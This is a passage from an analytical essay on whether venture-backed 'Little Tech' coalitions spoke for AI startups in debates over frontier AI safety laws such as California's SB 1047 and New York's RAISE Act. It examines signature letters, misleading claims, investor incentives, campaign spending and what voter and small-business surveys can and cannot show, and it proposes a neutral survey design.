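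| How much likelier an opponent was to speak up | Implied share opposed, among companies with a view |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 98% |
| 5 times | 90% |
| 10 times | 82% |
| 47 times | 50% |
| 100 times | 32% |

Opponents were probably much more likely to speak up than supporters. Y Combinator could send a finished letter to the thousands of founders it had funded, while the bill's sponsors were nonprofits with no comparable network. For the two sides to be equal in number, though, opponents would need to have been 47 times as likely to speak up, which seems too large a difference. But that figure counts only three supporters, which is low. Including the smaller AI companies on the legislature's lists raises the count to about eleven and lowers the required ratio to 13.

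Opponents probably outnumbered supporters among startups that had a firm opinion in 2024. The number of startups with a firm opinion is unknown, but they could easily have been a minority. Most founders of two-year-old companies have little time to read a bill that imposes no duties on them.

### The claim that developers could go to jail

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." The warning was false and might have led busy founders to sign, so the signatures are weaker evidence of what founders thought of the bill.

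The claim came from a real provision of SB 1047, which until August required developers of covered models to certify certain facts about risk and compliance to the state under penalty of perjury. Wiener called the claim "categorically false" on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, and explained that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. Honest mistakes and wrong predictions about what a model will do are not perjury.

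Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct," which concedes the main point. It then argued more narrowly that officers signing a certificate would have to judge which harms a model might reasonably cause and how large they might be, and might fear prosecution for leaving something out. It said their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

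Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, had made a similar argument two weeks before Y Combinator's letter. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), he accepted that perjury made sense for statements about the past. He worried about forecasts, because a jury ten years later, with no precedent to guide it, might not read a statement about future risk as he had meant it.

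One part of California's perjury law gives this narrower argument some support. The Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that someone does not know to be true as equivalent to one they know to be false. An officer who wrote that a model could not help build a weapon would therefore have taken more risk than one who wrote that the company's tests had found no such ability. But an honest belief is still a defence, and careful wording would have removed most of that risk. The provision could reasonably have worried the few labs that would have had to sign certificates, but it gave founders of application companies no reason to fear jail.

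Opponents made other misleading claims besides the one about jail. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception*, a polemic against Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, that the firm said developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for hazardous purposes. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. Y Combinator's letter suggested that the bill could cover Google's search algorithm. Wiener replied that no court would easily read it that way, given the bill's thresholds.

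Nobody knows how many founders signed because of the jail claim. The letter also objected to the computing threshold, the shutdown duty, vague wording and liability for other people's misuse, any of which could have led a founder to sign. Founders could also hear the other side from Wiener, who held a town hall and a roundtable with them around the end of May and spoke at Y Combinator in July. But those who signed in June did so before his written reply.

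### Opposition after the August amendments

The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury and met some other objections, but most of the organisations that had opposed the bill still did. On 27 August, eight of them, including Engine and Context Fund, asked for a veto in the letter published as R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They acknowledged that supporters had accepted several amendments in good faith, but still objected to regulating the development of models. They also argued that "average market prices" for cloud computing, which the bill used to calculate training costs, would be nearly impossible to determine because large customers negotiate their own terms.

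In September, NVCA (2024) renewed its opposition but no longer mentioned prison or the shutdown duty. It objected instead to inconsistent rules, compliance costs and liability. It could raise those objections to almost any state AI law, so they are less informative about what it disliked in this one.

The veto letter is the best evidence that some founders still objected to the final text. Danielle Fong of Lightcell Energy complained that "reasonable care", a phrase added to the bill only in August, was too unclear. Daniel Jeffries of Kentauros AI told Goldman in July that he had read every version of the bill and that its essence had not changed, giving the perjury requirement as an example. He signed the veto letter after legislators had removed that requirement, so it was evidently not his decisive objection.

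None of this shows what the 140 June signatories thought by September, and Y Combinator is not known to have asked them again. Those who had mainly feared jail would have had reason to change their minds, unlike those who objected to any state regulation of model development. Citing 140 founders as opponents of the bill that reached Newsom therefore assumes that none of them had changed their minds.

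### Investors' interests and founders' dependence

Andreessen Horowitz had invested in companies that the bill might have covered, including the heavily funded startups it mentioned in its August letter. It had also invested in OpenAI and xAI, both large companies. According to Lovely, the firm had invested in the $1 billion company of Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose article against the bill did not mention the connection.

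An investor with stakes in both large labs and small application companies may not want what most of its companies want. A hypothetical fund might hold stakes worth $1 billion in 100 companies, with half of that value in one AI lab. A law that reduced the lab's value by 2% would cost the fund $10 million. If the same law made the other 99 companies 1% more valuable because customers trusted AI more, the fund would gain $5 million from them. The fund would still lose $5 million overall, so it would have a reason to oppose a law that helped 99 of its 100 companies.

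Venture returns usually come from a few big successes, so the example is plausible. But it assumes that the law would help application companies, which Notion believed and the investors denied. If the investors were right that the bill would reduce the supply of open models, both the fund and its small companies would have lost. The coalitions and many startups may well have had the same interest in open models. They were more likely to differ over duties for the largest labs.

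After the veto, Fortune (2024) quoted Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who led much of the firm's public campaign, as saying that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias and should be a voice in the debate without driving it. But on SB 1047, he said, "I was actually driving the conversation."

Founders also depend on investors in ways that affect what they will say in public. To describe how investors help, NVCA told Newsom that venture capitalists often sit on startups' boards, advise them and share their contacts. But a founder who needs another funding round within a year has a mild reason to sign a letter investors are circulating, and a stronger reason not to campaign against them.

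Black Forest Labs shows how hard it is to separate dependence on investors from agreement with them. Seven of its staff signed the veto letter weeks after the company announced a first funding round led by Andreessen Horowitz, but the company also released open-weight models, which gave its staff their own reason to dislike the bill. There is no evidence that Y Combinator or Andreessen Horowitz pressured anyone to sign, and Depict.ai backed the bill despite Y Combinator's funding. Dependence on investors makes the signatures somewhat weaker evidence of what founders privately thought, but it doesn't show that they were insincere.

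### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

After 2024 the coalitions relied less on founders' signatures and more on a permanent organisation, advertising and election spending. Axios (2025) reported that the American Innovators Network launched on 2 April 2025. Its launch statement described it as solely committed to representing Little Tech. It named five partners that day, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and three startups in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested (Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph).

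A year later the network had a broader base. American Innovators Network (2026) listed 31 partners, or 28 without Andreessen Horowitz, its Speedrun programme for young startups, and Y Combinator. Slingshot AI's general counsel said that the network gave companies like his "a seat at the table," so it had authorisation from at least one startup. But 28 companies would be only 0.7% of NVCA's count for California alone, and not all of them are small. They include Scale AI, nearly half of which Meta bought in 2025.

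The network's main early target was New York's RAISE Act. City & State New York (2025) reported that the network told legislators in a memo that it supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" but that these bills went too far. Transformer found that the network had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state by October 2025. Its lobbying contracts were worth more than $250,000, and one provided for "grassroots mobilization" through social media, petitions and community outreach. Google had shown the network's advertisements against the act more than six million times, and some of its Facebook advertisements offered viewers a form letter to send to the governor.

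Letters that a lobbying firm was hired to produce are poor evidence of how many startups would have objected without the firm's help. People recruited by a campaign can still sincerely agree with it, though, and supporters of these bills used similar methods.

American Innovators Network's *Stop the RAISE Act* warned that early-stage startups "still refining their models could be forced to shut down." Hardly any early-stage startup would have met the $100 million spending test in the version that passed in June 2025. Like the jail claim in 2024, this advertising presented a burden meant for the largest developers as a threat to small ones.

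The investors' letter of 29 May 2025 against the same act made clearer whom it represented. All 31 signatories in the Empire Report version signed as investors or investment firms, including ten from Union Square Ventures and two who had founded the eyewear company Warby Parker. The signatories said there were more than 2,000 AI startups in New York City but did not claim to have consulted them.

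American Innovators Network took a softer line when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the network said that it shared the act's aim of greater transparency and appreciated her amendments, but worried about a patchwork of state laws "for small developers to navigate." It had previously said that the earlier bill could close startups down. If it spoke for startups then, it presumably did so here too, and legislators would have heard two quite different views of frontier transparency laws from Little Tech in about six months. Hochul's changes to the act account for part of the difference.

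The largest sums went into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money independently of candidates. It started in August 2025 with $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, people at OpenAI and others, according to Moore (2025) in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

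One of those lawmakers, RAISE Act co-author Alex Bores, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost in June. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours AI regulation, together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. These figures come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

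Startups did not supply most of this money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) attributes more than $180 million in political giving to a small group of AI companies, executives and investors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Andreessen and Horowitz. The sums show how much these donors cared about AI policy, but not how many startups agreed with them. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) reports that most of the money crypto and AI groups put into competitive races in November backed losing candidates. Those results don't show how many startups agreed either, because few of the voters who decided the races run AI companies.

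Shared funding with people at OpenAI is hard to reconcile with the idea that Little Tech is a political interest separate from the biggest companies. So is the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, apparently for the 2025 proposal to pause state AI laws, which includes Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network alongside Google and Meta. There is nothing improper in this shared position, since small and large companies can both prefer one federal rule, but the coalitions had often argued that frontier bills would entrench companies like Google and Meta.

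### The same tests for the bills' supporters

The startups that supported these bills did not represent startups in general any better than the venture-led coalitions did. Notion, Imbue and Magic could speak only for themselves and were far better funded than a typical startup. The smaller supporters were more typical, but there were few of them, and some had ties to people who fund AI safety work.

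The founders and small companies that supported the bills had mixed interests, as did the bills' opponents. Like other application companies, Notion had an interest in leaving safety duties with the companies that train models, but a shortage of open models would have hurt it less than many others. A testing company that supports audits has as direct a commercial interest as an investor who opposes them, even if the sums are much smaller. Large companies also paid for campaigns on both sides, and Anthropic has funded Public First.

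Notion and the seven companies behind SB 53 wrote only on their own behalf, and none of them said that startups in general supported the bills, so they needed much less evidence than anyone claiming to be the voice of Little Tech. The sponsors came closer to overclaiming when they publicised these few companies, as did Bores when he cited New York startups without naming them.

### The coalitions' best case

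The strongest evidence that the coalitions spoke for startups is that many founders opposed SB 1047 under their own names, while very few supported it. Opposing it publicly took at least a little courage, because the local state senator had written it and said that 77% of likely voters supported it. Some founders who had not signed Y Combinator's letter also agreed with the coalitions. Simon Bain, for example, who runs the software company OmniIndex, told ITPro that regulators were wasting their time on scaremongering and kill switches.

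Founders had also begun to organise before Y Combinator took a public position. Lengerich said he and others had talked to Wiener's office early on, then went public because they felt it was not taking their concerns seriously enough. Bloomberg Law reported in early June that startups had become increasingly vocal over the previous month, but that not all of them were opposed. Investors amplified this existing opposition and supplied much of its language.

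A lack of organisation also probably doesn't fully explain why the supporters were so few. Three sponsors worked on SB 1047 for months and had a strong reason to look for friendly startups, because the bill's effect on startups was its main political weakness, but they found only about a dozen. If a large majority of California's AI startups had quietly favoured the bill, the sponsors should have been able to find more, even allowing for founders who were afraid to annoy their investors. This is much less surprising if most startups had no view, since neither side could easily recruit a founder who had not read the bill and did not expect to need to.

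## What surveys show about smaller AI firms' views

No published survey appears to have measured AI startups' views on laws against catastrophic risk. The closest surveys covered small technology firms' views on AI regulation in general, small businesses' views on conflicting state laws, and California voters' views on SB 1047. Each provides some evidence about AI startups, but less than its headline figure suggests.

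### What a survey would have to do

To survey AI startups representatively, a pollster would need a list of them and would have to choose companies from it at random. NVCA's count of over 4,200 venture-funded AI startups in California suggests that such a list is possible, although a good one would also include companies that never raised venture capital. If an investor emails a survey link to the companies it funds, or a campaign group posts one online, the answers come from people whom that organisation can reach and who care enough to reply. Collecting more answers in the same way doesn't make the sample representative.

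The question also has to describe the proposed duties and identify the developers who would have them, because a founder might take "AI regulation" to mean privacy rules, copyright or Colorado's law on automated decisions. Someone who dislikes all three could still support California requiring Google to publish a safety plan.

Sample size is the easy part. If a share p of startups holds an opinion, a random sample of n firms will estimate that share, 19 times out of 20, to within about

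1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly split, so pollsters usually quote it for that case. Halving the margin takes four times as many firms, so with an even split it is 9.8 percentage points for 100 firms and 4.9 points for 400.

The formula is valid only if every chosen firm answers. Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 startups and 400 reply, 60% of them in favour of a bill. The margin of error is still about 5 points, but it applies to all 1,000 only if the 400 resemble the rest. If just 30% of the silent firms favour the bill, true support is 42%, and the poll wrongly shows a majority in favour. Without any assumption about the silent firms, support could be anywhere from 24% to 84%, and the signature counts were so uninformative for the same reason.

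### Polls of founders

Supabase, which sells database software to developers, surveyed over 2,000 founders and "builders" for *State of Startups 2025* (2025) about the tools they use, how they sell and how they approach AI. Mercury, which provides banking services to startups, surveyed 1,500 American entrepreneurs whose companies were less than six years old. According to Boston 25 News' *Startups are strangely upbeat in 2025* (2025), 60% of the businesses that had significantly adopted AI said they had become significantly more confident in their finances.

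Mercury also asked about AI spending in 2026. Technology companies spent the most, but only 6% of them spent more than $100,000 a month. That is $1.2 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, so nearly all of these companies would have been far from having any duties under the bills. Companies with customers like Mercury's could add two questions about frontier laws to a survey they already run, although their customers are not a random sample of startups either.

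Generationship (2025), a partnership between a startup investor and a technologist, created a questionnaire asking founders of AI companies what they need. Anyone with the web link could fill it in, and the organisers offered free office hours to the five people with the most insightful comments. The questionnaire was a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it couldn't show how common any view is. No results seem to have appeared.

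Headlines sometimes make small discussions sound like surveys. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* (2026) describes a roundtable that the American Innovators Network sponsored during New York Tech Week. The guests warned that fifty sets of state rules could kill small teams, and one cited the difficulty of complying with every privacy law as an example. They may have been right, but a sponsored discussion among invited guests cannot establish what startups in general fear. Privacy laws also apply to many small companies that frontier AI laws do not cover.

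A search in late 2026 found no poll of AI startups on catastrophic-risk law. It covered web pages on polls of founders, startups and technology workers from 2025 and 2026; material from Engine and the American Innovators Network; and academic preprints on founders' opinions. It did not cover surveys of European startups on the EU AI Act, general surveys of AI researchers or news archives. A coalition could also have commissioned a poll and not published the results.

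A European survey might be of limited use in judging small firms' views on frontier AI safety bills, because much of the EU AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. A startup that sells hiring software could have duties of its own under the Act. The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and only a survey that asked about those rules separately would come close to measuring views on frontier bills.

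### Small technology firms

The closest available survey comes from ACT, a trade association for small technology companies. Its *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports an online poll of 516 owners and senior managers, conducted by the polling firm TechnoMetrica between 21 and 27 August 2025. The respondents' companies had at most 250 employees and less than $35 million in revenue. More than half of respondents thought regulation would speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 19% thought it would slow adoption.

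That sounds like good news for supporters of regulation, but opponents could quote the same survey:

| Subject | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation's future effect on AI adoption | All firms | 54% faster, 19% slower, 17% no effect, 10% unsure |
| How far regulation hinders adoption now | Firms that use AI | 23% significantly or completely, 25% moderately, 26% slightly, 24% not at all |
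| Whether regulation has delayed their products | Firms that develop AI | 12% significantly, 32% somewhat, 54% not at all |
| Confidence that they could comply with new rules | All firms | 42% very confident, 48% somewhat confident |

These answers are compatible, because a manager can find today's rules a nuisance and still expect clearer ones to reassure customers. But a lobbyist could truthfully report either that most small technology firms expect regulation to help AI spread or that nearly three-quarters of those using AI say regulation holds them back.

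ACT's report summarises its survey questions without printing them in full. If the first answer option included "clarity and trust," that wording gave respondents a reason to choose it.

The surveyed firms also differ from the AI companies at issue. Only 5%, or about 26 companies, worked mainly in emerging technologies such as AI, robotics and connected devices. Most of the rest provided IT services, software or consulting. Although 56% said they developed AI, the median developer spent $41,300 on it in 2025, and two-thirds used OpenAI's models. They were largely application companies, and they were not asked about rules for their AI suppliers. When ACT's pollster asked for a single top concern about AI, 9% chose government regulation, compared with 32% for data security and 27% for reliability. This fits the suspicion that many small firms have no strong opinion about frontier bills, but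 doesn't confirm it.

### Small businesses in general

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business and opposed SB 1047, runs a much larger survey. Teneo Research surveyed 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025 for the Chamber's *Empowering Small Business* (2025). In the question most relevant to frontier laws, Teneo asked owners whether they were "worried that having to comply with different state laws on privacy, AI, and technology" outside their home state would raise their compliance and litigation costs. The share who agreed rose 14 points in a year to 65%.

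The question combines three kinds of law, so a shop owner who worries only about privacy rules would agree. It also asks people whether they share a worry instead of having them choose between two positions, and some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. The Chamber recommends that Congress override comprehensive state AI laws, and the answers do suggest that small businesses would welcome fewer sets of rules. But the answers don't show whether those businesses object to a law that imposes no duties on them.

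The survey also asked owners about rules that would require businesses to tell customers when they use AI, explain how it might affect them, assess risks and have a person oversee consequential decisions. Almost all owners (95%) expected some difficulty complying. Unlike the duties in frontier bills, these would fall on companies that use AI.

Few of the businesses build AI. Among those that use it, only 8% relied mostly or entirely on tools they had developed themselves, while 63% relied mostly or entirely on other companies' tools. About 77% of AI users said limits on their access to AI would hurt their bottom line. Both sides of the SB 1047 debate could cite that figure, because it reflects small firms' dependence on their suppliers but doesn't measure whether safety duties would make those suppliers less reliable.

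The Chamber had already used an earlier edition of the survey as evidence against SB 1047. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) says that nearly a third of California's small businesses used AI to increase their profits and that 60% of small businesses thought it would help them, then argues that the bill would deter small firms from using open models. The survey supports the claim that small businesses like AI, but the claim about the bill's effect is the Chamber's own argument.

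The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) used a better method to survey a similar population. Ipsos interviewed 750 small-business owners and operators for the Foundation and weighted their answers to match official counts by region, industry and size. Researchers could survey AI startups the same way if reliable counts of them existed.

Groups friendlier to regulation have not provided the missing data. Small Business Majority's *Voice of Main Street* (2026) reports a survey of 237 owners in the organisation's own network, taken in May and June 2026. The survey covers tariffs, childcare, paid leave and rising costs, but includes no question about AI. About 4% of those who named their industry, or roughly eight people, worked in software or technology. The organisation gives a margin of error of 6 points, which applies at most to its own network because other small businesses could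 not be selected.

### Interviews, researchers and technology workers

Engine, a startup advocacy group, says it talks to founders every day and hears "a wide range of positions" on policy, so it is harder to treat Engine's position as theirs. Engine's *Research & Reports* describes a study of startup acquisitions that included interviews with over a dozen founders, investors and accelerators. A dozen good interviews can uncover a problem that no pollster thought to ask about, such as the supply of open models, but they can't show what share of startups have it.

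AI researchers are another possible stand-in for founders, and some work at startups. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares their opinions with the public's. Its subject is AI systems that might have experiences, which is very different from catastrophic risk. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public's average agreement that governments should regulate such systems now was 0.81, while the researchers' was −0.09. Both groups firmly rejected never regulating them, with averages of −0.99 for the public and −1.17 for researchers. On this subject, the researchers differed from the public mainly about timing. It would be risky to assume that founders share the public's views on frontier bills.

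ITPro's *American tech workers want AI regulation* reports that three-quarters of 300 data, privacy and AI specialists supported federal and state regulation. The survey was commissioned by Collibra, which sells data management software and could gain customers from stricter rules. "Regulation" could mean almost anything, and the respondents could work at banks as well as startups, so the result doesn't isolate the views of small AI firms.

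The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,000 California voters about the frontier AI bill SB 1047 in an online poll on 9 July 2024 and reported tech workers' answers separately. According to *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Croostabs* (2024), 64% of the tech workers supported the bill and 17% opposed it. The institute put tech workers in the headline of its press release, *New Poll*, but neither document gives how many tech workers were polled.

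The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many respondents worked in tech. Overall, 52% of respondents wanted Newsom to sign the bill, compared with 50% outside tech and 64% in it, which implies that tech workers made up about a seventh of the weighted sample. The same calculation with the unsure answers gives about a fourteenth, and rounding could explain the difference. These shares suggest that roughly 70 to 140 respondents worked in tech. Scaling up the institute's stated margin of error of 5.2 points for the whole sample gives about 14 to 20 points for this group.

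The tech workers' support was probably real, because a 47-point lead is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. The small gap between them and other voters could easily be due to chance. The group would have included engineers at Google and IT staff at hospitals, and perhaps very few people from AI startups.

### How wording moved voters on SB 1047

The California polls are useful here mainly as a warning about question wording. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), a poll of 800 likely voters conducted from 18 to 22 May, found 77% support for a proposal under which developers of the most powerful AI systems would test them for catastrophic risks and "add reasonable safeguards". The bill's sponsors quoted this result for months. The poll's description of the proposal included no argument against the bill and did not mention costs, startups or open models.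 The American Prospect reported that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, had commissioned the poll.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, commissioned its own poll from the firm Bold Decision. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 28% of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. According to the question, "small startup companies" could face fines in the tens of millions of dollars under the bill for not carrying out the orders of "state bureaucrats," and such laws might drive investment and jobs out of California. Just before this question, respondents had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state within five years.

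The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question used language from the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. The bill did include large fines, but they applied only to developers so big that few people would call them small startups.

Two other polls gave voters arguments from both sides. AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024) includes the opponents' worry that laws like this would "hit small AI developers and open source developers hardest". In September, after complaints about its earlier questions, the institute wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, and published the result as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

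| Poll (all 2024) | Voters | What the question told them | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 | Supporters' case only | 77% | Not in the published summary |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 | Both cases, including the worry about small developers | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 | Opponents' case only, with fines on "small startup companies" stated as fact | 28% | 46% |
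| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | 1,018 | Both cases, including harm to open-source AI and competition | 62% | 25% |

The first and third results are 49 points apart. Sampling error could account for about 5 of those, and Californians are unlikely to have changed their minds so much between May and August and then changed back in September. Most of the gap must come from what the pollsters told people. Nobody can say how much came from the sentence about startups, because the polls also differed in their other arguments, the questions that came first and how they selected people.

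The jointly written poll deserves the most weight because its two authors were on opposing sides, and each had a reason to object if the other slanted it. Its later questions gave voters more of the opponents' case, and support fell. When voters had to choose between fuller arguments, 54% sided with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When they read lists of prominent people and groups on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. Even in this poll, startups appeared only on the list of critics, which included "many AI startups and investors".

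Later polls have mostly found large majorities in favor of frontier AI laws. *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025) reported that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it. *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (GBH, 2026) reported on a poll sponsored by Anthropic, in which 75% of Massachusetts voters supported a bill that would, among other AI rules, require major developers to write safety frameworks.

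Voter polls cannot show whether startups want a frontier bill, even when a large majority of voters supports it. If California's 4,200 venture-funded AI startups had two founders each, and all of them were among the state's roughly 22 million registered voters, a random poll of 1,000 voters would include an average of 0.4 founders. These polls can show whether a legislator risks losing votes by supporting the bill.

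### A questionnaire that would settle it

A university or another neutral pollster could run the survey, with a supporter and an opponent of frontier laws agreeing on the wording as Ball and the institute did. One founder or senior officer would answer for each company, and investors would never see individual answers. Eight questions would be enough:

1. Which best describes your company's main work: building products on other companies' models, fine-tuning or releasing open-weight models, training models intended to reach the frontier, or selling AI testing and safety tools?
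2. How much did the computing for your largest training run cost?
3. As far as you know, does your company have any duties under California's SB 53?
4. Suppose a law applied only to companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, which costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Would you support or oppose making them publish a safety plan and report serious incidents?
5. Would you support or oppose making the same companies pay for a yearly outside audit?
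6. Would you support or oppose barring them from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties?
7. Would the duties in questions 4 to 6 make each of these better, worse or no different for your company: the price of models, the supply of open-weight models, and customers' trust in AI?
8. Has an investor, supplier or campaign group asked your company to take a public position on a bill like this?

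Questions 4 to 6 roughly follow SB 53, the Illinois law and SB 1047, so the answers would show where support ends. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) includes a similarly specific question for the general public, about requiring companies to disclose safety tests of "their most powerful AI systems". Each question needs a "don't know" option, because a large number of startups with no opinion would be an important result. Question 3 would show how much opposition comes from founders who wrongly think the law applies to them.

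A random half of the companies would read a short argument from each side before question 4, and the other half would read none. With 200 companies in each half, the survey could detect a wording effect of about 10 points. This would measure the effect much more cleanly than comparing polls by rival campaigns.

A survey should report results separately for the four kinds of company because their stakes differ so much. A simple random sample of 400 might include only two or three young labs, so the pollster should approach every lab and draw larger random samples of the other kinds. Any combined figure would then need weighting by each group's share of startups. Leaving aside the few labs, suppose application companies make up 80% of startups, fine-tuning companies 15% and testing companies 5%. If 60%, 40% and 90% of these groups, respectively, support a duty, overall support is 58.5%, whereas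 a simple average of the three groups would give 63%.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. Paying 400 respondents $100 each would cost $40,000, much less than the American Innovators Network spent on its New York campaign.

Getting busy founders to reply would be harder. If 70% of the invited companies replied and 72% of those supported a duty, supporters would be a majority of all invited companies even if every company that didn't reply was opposed. A response rate that high is unlikely. With a lower one, the pollster could pick 50 of the companies that didn't reply at random, keep phoning until nearly all had answered, and use their answers to estimate the views of the rest.
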